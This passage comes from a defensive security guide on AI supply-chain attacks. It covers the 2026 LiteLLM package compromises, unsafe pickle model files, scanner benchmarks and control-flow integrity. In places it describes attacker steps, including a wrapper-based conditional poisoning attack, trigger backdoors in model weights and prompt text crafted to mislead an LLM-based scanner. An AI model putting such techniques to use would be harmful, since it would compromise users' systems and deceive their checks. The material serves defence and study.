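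The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), people noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new processes until machines crashed.

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says it quarantined them 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, and counts over 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because the first report took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would mean nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual 1,700 or so a minute across all versions of LiteLLM. To be safe, a firm checking its own exposure should use the longer window that the founders give to users, from 10:39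 to 16:00 UTC.

The scale became clearer only in August, when the security firm CloudSEK analysed stolen data that the attackers had left publicly accessible. In *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, paddo (2026) reports CloudSEK's figures of more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says more cautiously that the attack may have exposed the organisations' credentials.

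In a second campaign in May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a client library for Mistral's models. This did not affect LiteLLM, which calls Mistral's service directly over the web instead of installing the library. Removing a dependency that the firm doesn't need is an easy way to avoid this risk.

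### October 2026: a hijacked pipeline

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new pipeline with isolated steps and began signing its container images. In October an attacker took over that pipeline. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe how, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds exact times:

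1. On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to one of its internal tools, a platform for running AI agents, in a public repository. The team soon noticed, removed the file and put the key on a list for revocation. Nobody revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository, with no further two-factor check.
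3. That evening, the attacker used the token to run jobs that extracted two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs.
4. On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source code from a lookalike repository, under the name Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker switched off the protection with the owner's token.
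5. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.
6. At 11:39 UTC the pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI. The container images followed at 11:46.

Step 5 would normally have failed, because a release needed approval from a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. The team had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster. Pressure for fixes was probably high, since six days before the attack *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) had reported serious vulnerabilities and advised users to patch immediately. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, however. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed it with the owner's token, though this would have left more conspicuous entries in the audit log.

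A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported the release at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, 1 hour and 44 minutes after it was uploaded. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run.

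### Lock files with hashes

A lock file fixes exact versions, so it also keeps out unexpected releases. It should include a *hash* of each package file, a checksum that changes if anyone alters the file. The installer recomputes the hash after downloading and stops if it doesn't match. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze` has no hashes and so isn't a proper lock file.

Pinning an exact version would have been enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, since the harmful code came in new versions. Hashes help detect a wrong file that has the expected version number, such as one from a tampered mirror or, in the torchtriton case, from the wrong package index.

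Many users had no such protection. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 260,000 in an average period of 2 hours and 32 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000 downloads in March, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and took the newest version. The estimate assumes normal traffic that day. The download count also isn't the number of victims, because one build server can download the same package many times.

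With a lock file, the firm is at risk only when it refreshes the file. If it does so once a week at a random hour, its chance of hitting the March window was about 1.5%, and the October window about 1%. If a refresh does pick up the malicious version, the lock file records it with a matching hash, and every later install accepts it. Maintaining the file takes little work, but someone has to keep refreshing it, or known vulnerabilities accumulate.

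A Python lock file also covers only Python packages. LiteLLM's weak point in March was a scanner in its build pipeline. PyPI advises projects to use commit hashes to identify the pipeline steps they borrow from GitHub, because the author of a step can move a version tag to different code. Container images similarly need to be identified by *digest*, a hash of the image's contents that always refers to the same image. Users of LiteLLM's official image were safe in March, but in October the attacker's image was available under the tags latest and main-stable, so a server that fetched either tag received it even if the server's configuration hadn't changed.

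### Waiting a few days

A waiting period, or *dependency cooldown*, makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. By then, somebody has usually found any malware and PyPI has removed it. In uv, this setting is called `exclude-newer`, and PyPI announced an equivalent for pip 26.1 called `uploaded-prior-to`. For a three-day wait, the value in both is `P3D`.

| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | Effect of a three-day wait |
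|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Blocks it for the first three days only |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, December 2024 | About 12 hours | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Blocks them |
| telnyx, same campaign, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Blocks it |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Blocks it |

A six-hour delay would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. A three-day delay gives people much more time to notice a malicious release, though it would have been too short for torchtriton. The setting works only for Python packages, so a server that fetches LiteLLM as a container image needs a separate delay.

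If everyone waited to install new releases, there would be fewer users to discover malware. In March, users whose machines crashed were the first to notice it, and without them the package might have stayed up longer. But researchers also examine new releases without running them in production, and in October one of them reported the malware within 27 minutes. Widespread waiting could still delay detection across the ecosystem, but a single firm loses nothing by letting others install first.

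The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is slower patching. The first recorded attack on LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw from April came a little over five days after the project's advisory. A three-day wait for the fixed version would have left operators more than two days to install it before the attack, but a seven-day wait could have ended as much as 41 hours after the attack.

The start of the waiting period also matters. Installers count from the upload. Scanners that use GitHub's database reported the flaw on 24 April at the earliest. If the firm's own policy had required a three-day wait from its scanner's report rather than from the upload, the fix would have come about 36 hours too late.

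Attackers may not leave that much time in future. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch as "an immediate blueprint" before users have upgraded. It has therefore started a private registry that provides fixes for its most severe flaws before their public release. Firms without access will get those fixes later and should install them as soon as they are public.

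The waiting period therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default. With pip, an operator can skip it manually by setting the delay to P0D (zero days) for one command that names the exact version. But this also lifts the delay for everything else the command installs, including new dependencies. It is safer to change only that package's entry in the lock file, or to use uv's option for exempting a single package.

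The exception should cover only one version, whose number the operator has checked against the project's advisory. After Woollacott's report, a firm might well have exempted every LiteLLM release to get fixes quickly, and six days later that exemption would have let in version 1.107.0.

### Trusted publishing

Maintainers' remaining defences are meant to ensure that only the real project can publish. With *trusted publishing*, maintainers tell PyPI which repository and workflow (a script of pipeline steps) may release their package. When the workflow runs, the hosting service, for example GitHub, issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns an upload token that expires within minutes, so the project no longer has to store a permanent one.

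Publishing with temporary tokens takes maintainers very little effort, and LiteLLM adopted it after March. If the project had done so earlier, the compromised scanner would have found no stored PyPI token to steal. LiteLLM would still have had to isolate the publishing step, because malware running in the same job can request a temporary token or alter the package before the upload.

In October, trusted publishing made no difference, because the attacker used the approved workflow. PyPI had no reason to refuse the upload.

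The firm can't turn this on for other people's packages, but it can prefer projects that use it. If the firm publishes its own packages, it should also follow PyPI's advice to require human review before each release.

### Attestations, and why the October signature was valid

An *attestation* is a signed statement about how a file was produced. On PyPI, it ties the file's hash to the workflow that published it, so users can notice when a release was published another way. In the Ultralytics case, the earlier malicious versions came from the hijacked build and had valid attestations, but the later ones, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen token, had none.

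The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard grades how far a user can trust such statements. At build level 1, the project provides a record of how it built the file, but the record is easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent the build steps from accessing the signing key. A project on a large hosting service can reach level 2 fairly easily, but level 3 often requires restructuring the build.

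Attestations would have helped in March only if LiteLLM had already been publishing them and users had been checking for them. A direct upload would then have stood out because it lacked one.

LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release in October. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a key, or a particular workflow, signed exactly this file, so it is no evidence that the source code was harmless. The attacker had changed which source code went into the build, and every later step worked as designed. SLSA level 3 wouldn't have prevented this. The standard has a separate track for source code, whose top level requires two people to review each change, but this attacker held the tokens of two engineers and of an owner who could switch the rules off. Signed model files, the subject of the next section, have the same limitation.

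Comparing the release with the public source code would have worked better. Singh (2026) did this for the security firm SafeDep in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, and found that the published source archive had one line in a build file that appeared in no public commit. The installable wheels contained three extra files. The release didn't match its version tag either, since the code tagged v1.107.0 gave its version as 1.108.0.

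Such comparisons produce false alarms. Singh found four other files that differed from the public code, but LiteLLM's legitimate releases contained the same changes. A simpler check is to list the files in each new wheel and hold any release that adds a .pth file or sitecustomize.py, which Python also runs at every start. This check would have caught 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 but missed 1.82.7, which hid its code in an existing file.

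LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to *keyless* signing in mid-November. The release workflow now proves its identity to an outside service, which issues a certificate valid for a few minutes, so there is no stored key for an attacker to steal. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users verify the December images against the identity of that workflow in LiteLLM's release repository. But if an attacker took over the repository again, a malicious image would presumably pass this check too, because it would come from the expected workflow. Stricter control over who can change the repository matters more than keyless signing, but users cannot verify that control from outside.

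### A private mirror

A private mirror is a package server inside the firm's network. All the firm's machines install from it and can't reach PyPI directly. This protects them only if someone at the firm decides which versions the mirror offers. Many mirrors fetch whatever a machine requests from PyPI, and such a mirror would have delivered the malicious versions in both LiteLLM attacks. It might even have kept distributing them from its cache after PyPI had removed them.

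A mirror that admits new versions only after three days would have blocked both attacks. It applies the delay to everyone, including developers who forgot to configure their laptops. Some mirror products also store container images and can apply the same delay to them. To block a package like torchtriton, the mirror has to reserve the names of internal packages so that it never looks for them on PyPI. If developers' machines also enforce a waiting period, the mirror must pass on upload times so that installers can check each version's age.

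Running a mirror takes more work than the other controls. The firm has to secure and update another server, approve urgent fixes promptly, and deal with developers who want a new release the same day. For a small team, lock files and an installer delay give most of the benefit. Unlike them, a mirror logs which machine downloaded which version and when. paddo writes that after the March attack, nobody could work out their own exposure.

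### Signs of compromise

The firm should first check for the versions used in the two LiteLLM attacks, which were 1.82.7, 1.82.8 and 1.107.0. Tags such as `latest` now point to a clean image, so for container images the firm should compare digests or check whether a server fetched LiteLLM between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC on 21 October.

Other signs are in the directory where Python keeps installed packages, called site-packages:

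| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Added files | litellm_init.pth (only in 1.82.8) | cook.pth, cook.py, sitecustomize.py |
| Destination of stolen data | A domain with LiteLLM's name and the ending .cloud | A domain with LiteLLM's name and the ending .dev |
| Later activity | Attackers used stolen credentials | A background program ran every hour, stole data again and could download new code |

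An operator should search for these files with ordinary system tools. Dholakia and Jaffer's March instructions begin with `pip show`, which prints the installed version. But pip is a Python program, so on a machine with 1.82.8 or 1.107.0, that command would run the malware again.

Build servers often delete their working environment after each job, so a server may show no trace of the malicious release even if its keys were stolen. For these servers, the firm has to search its build logs for the affected versions, and Dholakia and Jaffer published scripts for doing so on GitHub and GitLab. The search should include projects that never named LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other tools may have installed it as a transitive dependency.

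### Isolate, revoke, rotate, rebuild

If the firm finds a malicious version on its gateway, it should assume that the attackers have every secret the machine could reach. Malware of this kind needs only seconds to send them off. Removing the package comes late in the response:

1. **Isolate** the machine from the network but keep a copy of its disk for investigation. In October this also stopped the hourly program from fetching new code.
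2. **Revoke** the old keys from a different, clean computer. This interrupts the service, but stolen keys remain usable until somebody cancels them. LiteLLM deleted its exposed file in May and left the key valid, which led to the October attack.
3. **Rotate**, which means issuing new keys to replace the old ones. They must not go onto the infected machine, where the malware could steal them as well.
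4. **Rebuild** the machine from a clean image and a lock file that predates the attack, and only then install the new keys.

A rebuild is safer than a clean-up after the October release, because the malware could download and run anything its operator chose, and nobody can be sure that it left behind only the three malicious files. For a gateway that runs in a container, a rebuild also takes little longer. Some guides still suggest a clean-up. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, advises users to delete the malicious files, reinstall version 1.106.2 and then replace all secrets. Deleting the files first is sensible, because pip would otherwise start the malware during the reinstallation.

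The secrets that the example firm should replace include its keys for every outside model provider, the gateway's database password and any cloud or SSH credentials on the machine. The October malware also took browser passwords, so an infected developer laptop exposes personal accounts and internal websites. The firm should replace cloud and model-provider keys first, because the October attacker began testing those the same day. It should then check its provider bills and cloud logs from the time of installation onwards for use it can't explain.

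If the firm publishes packages or container images, it should also check its own recent releases. PyPI describes how attackers use stolen publishing tokens to compromise the next project, which is how the compromise of Trivy spread to LiteLLM. During its response in October, LiteLLM closed its registries to new uploads and removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation until it knew which accounts the attacker controlled.

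## Loading model files safely

Some model files can run code on the machine that loads them. People expect code in a package, but they usually expect a downloaded model to contain only numbers.

### Why a model file can be a program

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, the Python format behind the ShadowMQ flaws. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows one by one to rebuild the saved object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these instructions import a Python function by name, some call the imported function with arguments from the file, and others change existing objects.

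Ordinary models need these instructions. A class can specify which function should rebuild its objects, such as one that reads weights into a tensor (an array of numbers). But pickle accepts almost any function. If the file names `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, the attacker's command runs while the model is loading. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists credential theft and remote control of the machine among the payloads that researchers have found in models on Hugging Face.

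Kellas and colleagues found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The samples differ, but newer models seem to use pickle much less. The firm will still come across pickle files, since the newer sample includes files from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

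### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, is similar but also includes the tokenizer and other settings.

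Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compare the formats of five common frameworks. With safetensors and GGUF added, the choice looks like this:

| Format | Contents | Code that can run |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Weights | None, unless the parser has a bug |
| GGUF | Weights, tokenizer, chat template, settings | None on loading, unless the parser has a bug; the template runs with each chat request |
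| PyTorch (.pt, .pth, often .bin) | Pickle instructions and weights | Any Python function, unless the loader restricts them |
| Keras (.keras) | A JSON description, weights, sometimes compiled Python code | The compiled code, if safe mode is off |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | The graph's operations, some of which can access files or the network |
| joblib (scikit-learn) | Pickle instructions | Any Python function |

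The firm should choose safetensors wherever the publisher offers it. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle copy in the same repository, so the firm must also make sure its software doesn't load that copy. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the setting `use_safetensors=True` prevents this.

An attacker may still be able to compromise a system that loads its weights from a data-only file. The parser that reads the file may have a memory-safety bug, which the firm can only patch. Some repositories include Python files that define the model's architecture, and Transformers runs these if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The *chat template* is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, so an altered template could add a hidden instruction to every prompt. Configuration files determine which components the library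 builds and with what settings. In Keras, discussed below, even plain JSON can lead to code execution.

### Restricting the loader

If a model comes only as a pickle file, PyTorch can load it with `weights_only=True`. The loader then accepts only a short list of functions for rebuilding tensors and simple objects, and raises an error on anything else. This setting has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

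The restriction has failed twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a crafted file run code even with the setting on. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a later flaw that could let a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the later flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). The setting is therefore worth relying on only in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later.

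PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that wasn't on PyTorch's list. Some library maintainers respond by turning the restriction off for all their users. The text-processing library flair does so inside its own loading function, where a user is unlikely to notice. The firm should search the code of the libraries it uses for `weights_only=False`.

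PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, instead creates a separate list for each library by analysing which functions that library's models need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues point out that the rejected harmless models included 36 of the 51 from YOLO, a popular image-recognition family, so PickleBall wouldn't suit a firm that relies on YOLO.

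Keras has a similar setting called *safe mode*, which is on by default. A .keras file describes the model in JSON, but a "Lambda" layer may contain compiled Python code, and safe mode refuses to load such layers. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading mechanisms that their developers promoted as secure. All six allowed code execution, and they included the first CVEs against safe mode. Keras 3.11.3 fixed one of these, CVE-2025-9905. Safe mode applies only to the newer .keras format, so it doesn't protect against code in an old .h5 file. Google no longer treats safe mode as a security boundary, and the firm shouldn't either.

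### What scanners catch

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and checks the functions that the file imports against a list. ModelScan flags functions known to be dangerous, while Fickling flags everything outside a short list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both methods.

The function's name is often not enough to go on. `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, appears in attacks but also in ordinary YOLO models. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, therefore records how the file would use each suspicious function, without running it, and asks a language model whether this fits the normal rebuilding of a model. They tested all four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

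| Scanner | Files with no verdict | False alarms | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 218 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 18 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 12 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 0 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes PickleScan look better than it is. Seven of the malicious files used packaging that machine-learning frameworks can open but the three older scanners can't. If the firm admitted every file that raised no alarm, PickleScan would let through at least those seven, or about 8% of the malicious files, so a file without a verdict should count as a failure.

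DITTO's results are much better, but Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark, and the results depend heavily on which language model DITTO uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of those were harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one such attempt its developers describe, but one case is too little evidence to rely on.

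### How far flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar traced what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models from a public database run by the security firm Protect AI, where most warnings concern unsafe file formats or hidden operations. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and followed Hugging Face's records of fine-tuned versions and its *Spaces*, which are small public web applications.

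| Where flagged models appeared | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub repositories that name them | 5,040 |
| Places in the code | 21,313 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 419 |
| Spaces | 1,239 |

One sentiment classifier appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

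These numbers measure exposure, not successful attacks. A model's name in source code doesn't prove that anyone loads it, and the model named most often was a Hugging Face test model. The labels are also doubtful. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions was Ultralytics' YOLO11, which Qin and colleagues judge harmless. They also inspected 21 model files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" and found nothing malicious.

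Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to find recurring patterns in how developers load models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. When the code did check something before loading a model, it was usually whether a copy was already on disk or which model to load.

They also identified 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the warning, and counted 553 of them as vulnerable. That count is probably too high because it includes PyTorch and Keras calls that leave out the safety setting, which current versions of both turn on by default. In 48 cases, however, developers had explicitly set `trust_remote_code=True`, which overrides any safe default.

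### Converting a file in a sandbox

The firm can convert a pickle model to safetensors, but the converter first has to load the pickle, and any malicious code in it runs at that point. The firm should therefore run the converter in a sandbox, here a disposable machine with no network access and no secrets. Loading the pickle with `weights_only=True` adds protection when the model supports it. The firm should copy only the new safetensors file out of the sandbox and then delete the machine.

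Converting a model file changes its hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. *Quantising*, which stores weights with fewer bits, has the same effect. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such step requires new hashes and a new signature.

Many people download models that a third party has already quantised. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation and get an identical file. None recorded enough information for this. All lacked details of the build environment, such as the compiler and its floating-point settings, which can change how the program rounds the weights.

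Liu and Tsai still tried to reproduce the quantised files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. Once they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each tensor, seven of eight quantised files matched bit for bit. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove tampering, but the firm can't rule it out either. It is simpler to download the original weights, check their signature and quantise them in-house.

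### What a signature covers

A model signature works much like the package signatures described earlier. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it has these steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's directory, including configuration files and the tokenizer.
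2. The publisher lists the hashes in a *manifest*, signs it and puts the result in a separate signature file.
3. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed manifest.
4. It also checks that the signature belongs to the key or identity that the user expects.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong because anyone can sign a model. A valid signature protects the user only if they know from another source who should have signed it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a free command-line tool that takes the expected signer's identity as an input.

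Nvidia signs every model version in its NGC catalogue this way. The OpenSSF has also worked with Google's model hub Kaggle on a prototype. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. Users' checking of signatures lags behind publishers' signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that servers still don't check signatures automatically when they download a model, so the firm has to add this check to its own start-up script.

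If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the firm can check the files against the revision and checksums in its own component list. This check detects any later change but can't confirm that the first download was genuine. Even a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the files are harmless, as LiteLLM's October release showed.

### Attacks through the files around the weights

Users usually reach a model through a *wrapper*, code that builds the prompt and formats the answer. In August 2026, Arif, Lou and Zheng showed in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* how an attacker could use the wrapper to change answers without altering the model's weights. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching hashes in a metadata file. The wrapper changed the model's answer only if the two matched, so someone who inspected either file alone might find nothing suspicious.

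Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. The hidden condition worked every time. In their main test, on five models, the altered answer reached the user in 91–100% of cases. Defences that scanned the metadata, the wrapper or the text reduced that rate only to 68–80%.

When a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper and metadata, the attack still succeeded 75–82% of the time. The exact rates are weak evidence, because it is unclear why a signature that checks neither of the files involved would help at all. Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack, because any later change to the wrapper breaks the signature. This works only if the signer's own copy was clean.

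Benchmarks would be a poor way to detect such tampering. On six of seven test sets, the model's score changed by less than two percentage points, because the scoring software ignored the added text.

The attack is awkward to carry out because the wrapper needs a secret key that isn't in the published files, so someone has to place the key on the victim's machine. A real attacker would probably choose something simpler. A wrapper is ordinary code, so one from a stranger can steal data without any hidden markers if the firm runs it. The firm should write its own wrapper or review a borrowed one like any other dependency, and include the wrapper, chat template and configuration in its own signed bundle.

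### Admitting a model to the example firm

Suppose the firm wants to offer its customers a model from IBM's Granite family. An employee downloads it to a separate machine that holds no keys, and nobody loads it until it has passed the first five checks:

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revision | The download matches one recorded commit hash | The request named only "latest" or a branch |
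| 2. Signature | It is valid for the identity in IBM's instructions and covers every file except Git's own | Any file is missing, added or changed, or someone else signed |
| 3. Weight format | All the weights are available as safetensors | The weights come only as pickle |
| 4. Custom code | The model needs no Python files from the repository | It needs `trust_remote_code=True` |
| 5. Template and settings | A reviewer can explain every instruction in the template and every unusual setting | Anything remains unexplained |
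| 6. First load, with network access blocked | The model loads, attempts no connections and answers a fixed set of prompts sensibly | It attempts a connection, crashes or gives strange answers |
| 7. Release | The firm signs the final bundle, and the server verifies it at every start | Any file differs from the signed bundle |

The firm should verify the signature before deleting anything, because the check would fail if a file were missing. It should then remove any pickle copies, even if the publisher is well known, since Qin and colleagues found a pickle-based file in a Granite repository with 2.6 million monthly downloads.

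A model that fails check 3 or 4 can still be accepted. If the model needs custom code, a developer can review the Python files and keep a fixed copy. If a Granite model came only as pickle, the firm would scan the file and convert it in the sandbox. The firm would reject the file if the scan returned no verdict. If the scan raised an alarm, a person would have to examine the flagged function, since PickleScan flags more than a quarter of harmless files. The converted model would then have to pass checks 4 to 7.

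If the firm quantises the model, it should do so before check 6, so that the test covers the version customers will use. The signed bundle should also include the firm's wrapper. In daily operation, a failed check should stop the server from starting and alert someone. If it only logs a warning, the server may run an altered model for weeks.

This process is most likely to fail because a developer takes a shortcut. Setting `weights_only=False` or `trust_remote_code=True` can often make a loading error disappear. The firm can search its code for both settings before every release and require a second person to approve any exception.

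### Weights trained to misbehave

None of these checks shows whether someone trained the model to misbehave. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a particular phrase. The backdoor is spread through the weights, which are ordinary numbers, so the file can be valid safetensors, pass every scan and carry a genuine signature.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list separate defences for this, such as checking the training data and testing for backdoors. The firm has no access to the training data of most open-weight models, so it has to rely largely on tests and trust in the publisher.

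Liu and Tsai mention a known attack that uses crafted full-precision weights, which can look harmless until someone quantises them. Quantising in-house doesn't prevent this attack, because the firm would produce the harmful version itself. Testing the quantised model may reveal the problem, but a test can easily miss a trigger that only the attacker knows. Software that acts on the model's answers should therefore not be able to run commands or release customer data without a separate check.

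## Control-flow integrity for native libraries

*Control-flow integrity* (CFI) tries to stop an attacker from using a memory-safety bug in a library to run code. It leaves the bug in place, but it can help when a legitimate library contains a bug that nobody has reported. Patching removes only known bugs, and intake checks keep out only planted code.

### From an overflow to a command

Most calls in a compiled program have a fixed destination encoded in the instruction. Other transfers are *indirect*, meaning the program reads the destination from memory just before going there. An attacker who can overwrite that memory can choose where the program goes.

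One target is the *return address*, the address where the caller resumes once the called function ends. The processor keeps it on the *stack* with the functions' local variables, so an overflow in a local buffer can replace it. The processor then jumps to the new address when the function ends. The other common target is a *function pointer*, a variable that holds a function's address so that the program can choose which function to call at run time.

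FFmpeg keeps a record for each buffer, including a pointer to the function that will release it. According to OSV, the overflow in the vLLM video flaw could overwrite this record, so that when FFmpeg tried to release the buffer, it called a function that runs operating-system commands. Requiring an API key did not prevent this, because one of vLLM's routes processed the video before checking the key.

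Such servers already had two older defences. One, *non-executable memory*, stops the processor from running data as code, so an attacker can't just send a program inside a video. But an attacker can still use code that is already in the process, as the vLLM attack did when it called a function in the C library. In *return-oriented programming*, an attacker writes a series of return addresses onto the stack, each leading to a few existing instructions that end in a return. Chained together, these fragments can do almost anything that new code could.

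*Address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) loads libraries at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where the useful code is. This fails once an address leaks. vLLM's error message to a client that sent an invalid image included a memory address, which cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8, according to NVD. A wrong guess usually crashes the process, but if the server restarts automatically, the attacker can try again and would need about eight attempts on average. Repeated crashes in a media decoder are therefore worth an alert even if the service recovers each time.

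### The original design

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues named the idea and gave it its first full treatment in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005). A tool analyses the program in advance and produces a *control-flow graph*, which records where each call, jump and return may go. It puts a label (a fixed bit pattern) at every permitted destination of an indirect transfer. Before each such transfer, it inserts a check that the destination has the expected label. If the label is wrong, the program stops. Direct calls need no check because their destinations can't change.

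In the paper's example, a sorting function receives a pointer to a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than". Both comparison functions carry the label 17, and the sorting function checks for 17 before calling. The program calls the sorting function from two places, so the instruction after each call carries the label 55, and the sorting function checks for 55 before it returns.

The design assumes a very strong attacker, who can change any data in memory between any two instructions. Abadi and colleagues proved for a simplified machine that the program still never leaves its graph. The result depends on these conditions:

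- The label patterns appear nowhere else in the code.
- Nobody can write to code while the program runs. Otherwise the attacker could erase a check.
- The processor never executes data. Otherwise the attacker could write new code that starts with the right label.
- The attacker can't change the few processor registers that the checks use.

The model does not cover hardware faults. FrameFlip, a Rowhammer attack, flips bits in a program's code and so violates the second condition without any write by the program.

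On a Pentium 4, the checks slowed a set of standard benchmarks by 0–45%, or 16% on average. They also allow the sorting function to return to either of the two calls, since both places have the label 55. A *shadow stack* solves this by keeping a second, protected copy of every return address. With a shadow stack, the average slowdown was 21%. Earlier protected shadow stacks had made programs take roughly 8 to 20 times as long.

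Abadi and colleagues also analyzed well-known exploits by hand, including one for a flaw in Windows' JPEG decoder. They concluded that CFI would have stopped all of them except Nimda and similar attacks, which used a badly parsed web address to make a program launch a command shell along a path that CFI allows. In a separate test, their prototype blocked every exploit in a suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests, which they had extended with newer techniques. This is good evidence that CFI worked against the attacks of the time, but none of those attackers were trying to bypass it.

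### Counting the destinations that remain

How much CFI restricts an attacker depends on how many destinations each check accepts. Suppose a video decoder has one indirect call, which releases a frame through a function pointer. The program contains four functions that it calls through pointers somewhere, and two have the type this call expects:

| Function | Input | Result | Coarse CFI | Type-based CFI |
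|---|---|---|---|---|
| `free_frame` | A frame | None | Accepts | Accepts |
| `recycle_frame` | A frame | None | Accepts | Accepts |
| `run_command` | Text | A number | Accepts | Rejects |
| `compare_scores` | Two numbers | A number | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Destinations left** | | | **4** | **2** |

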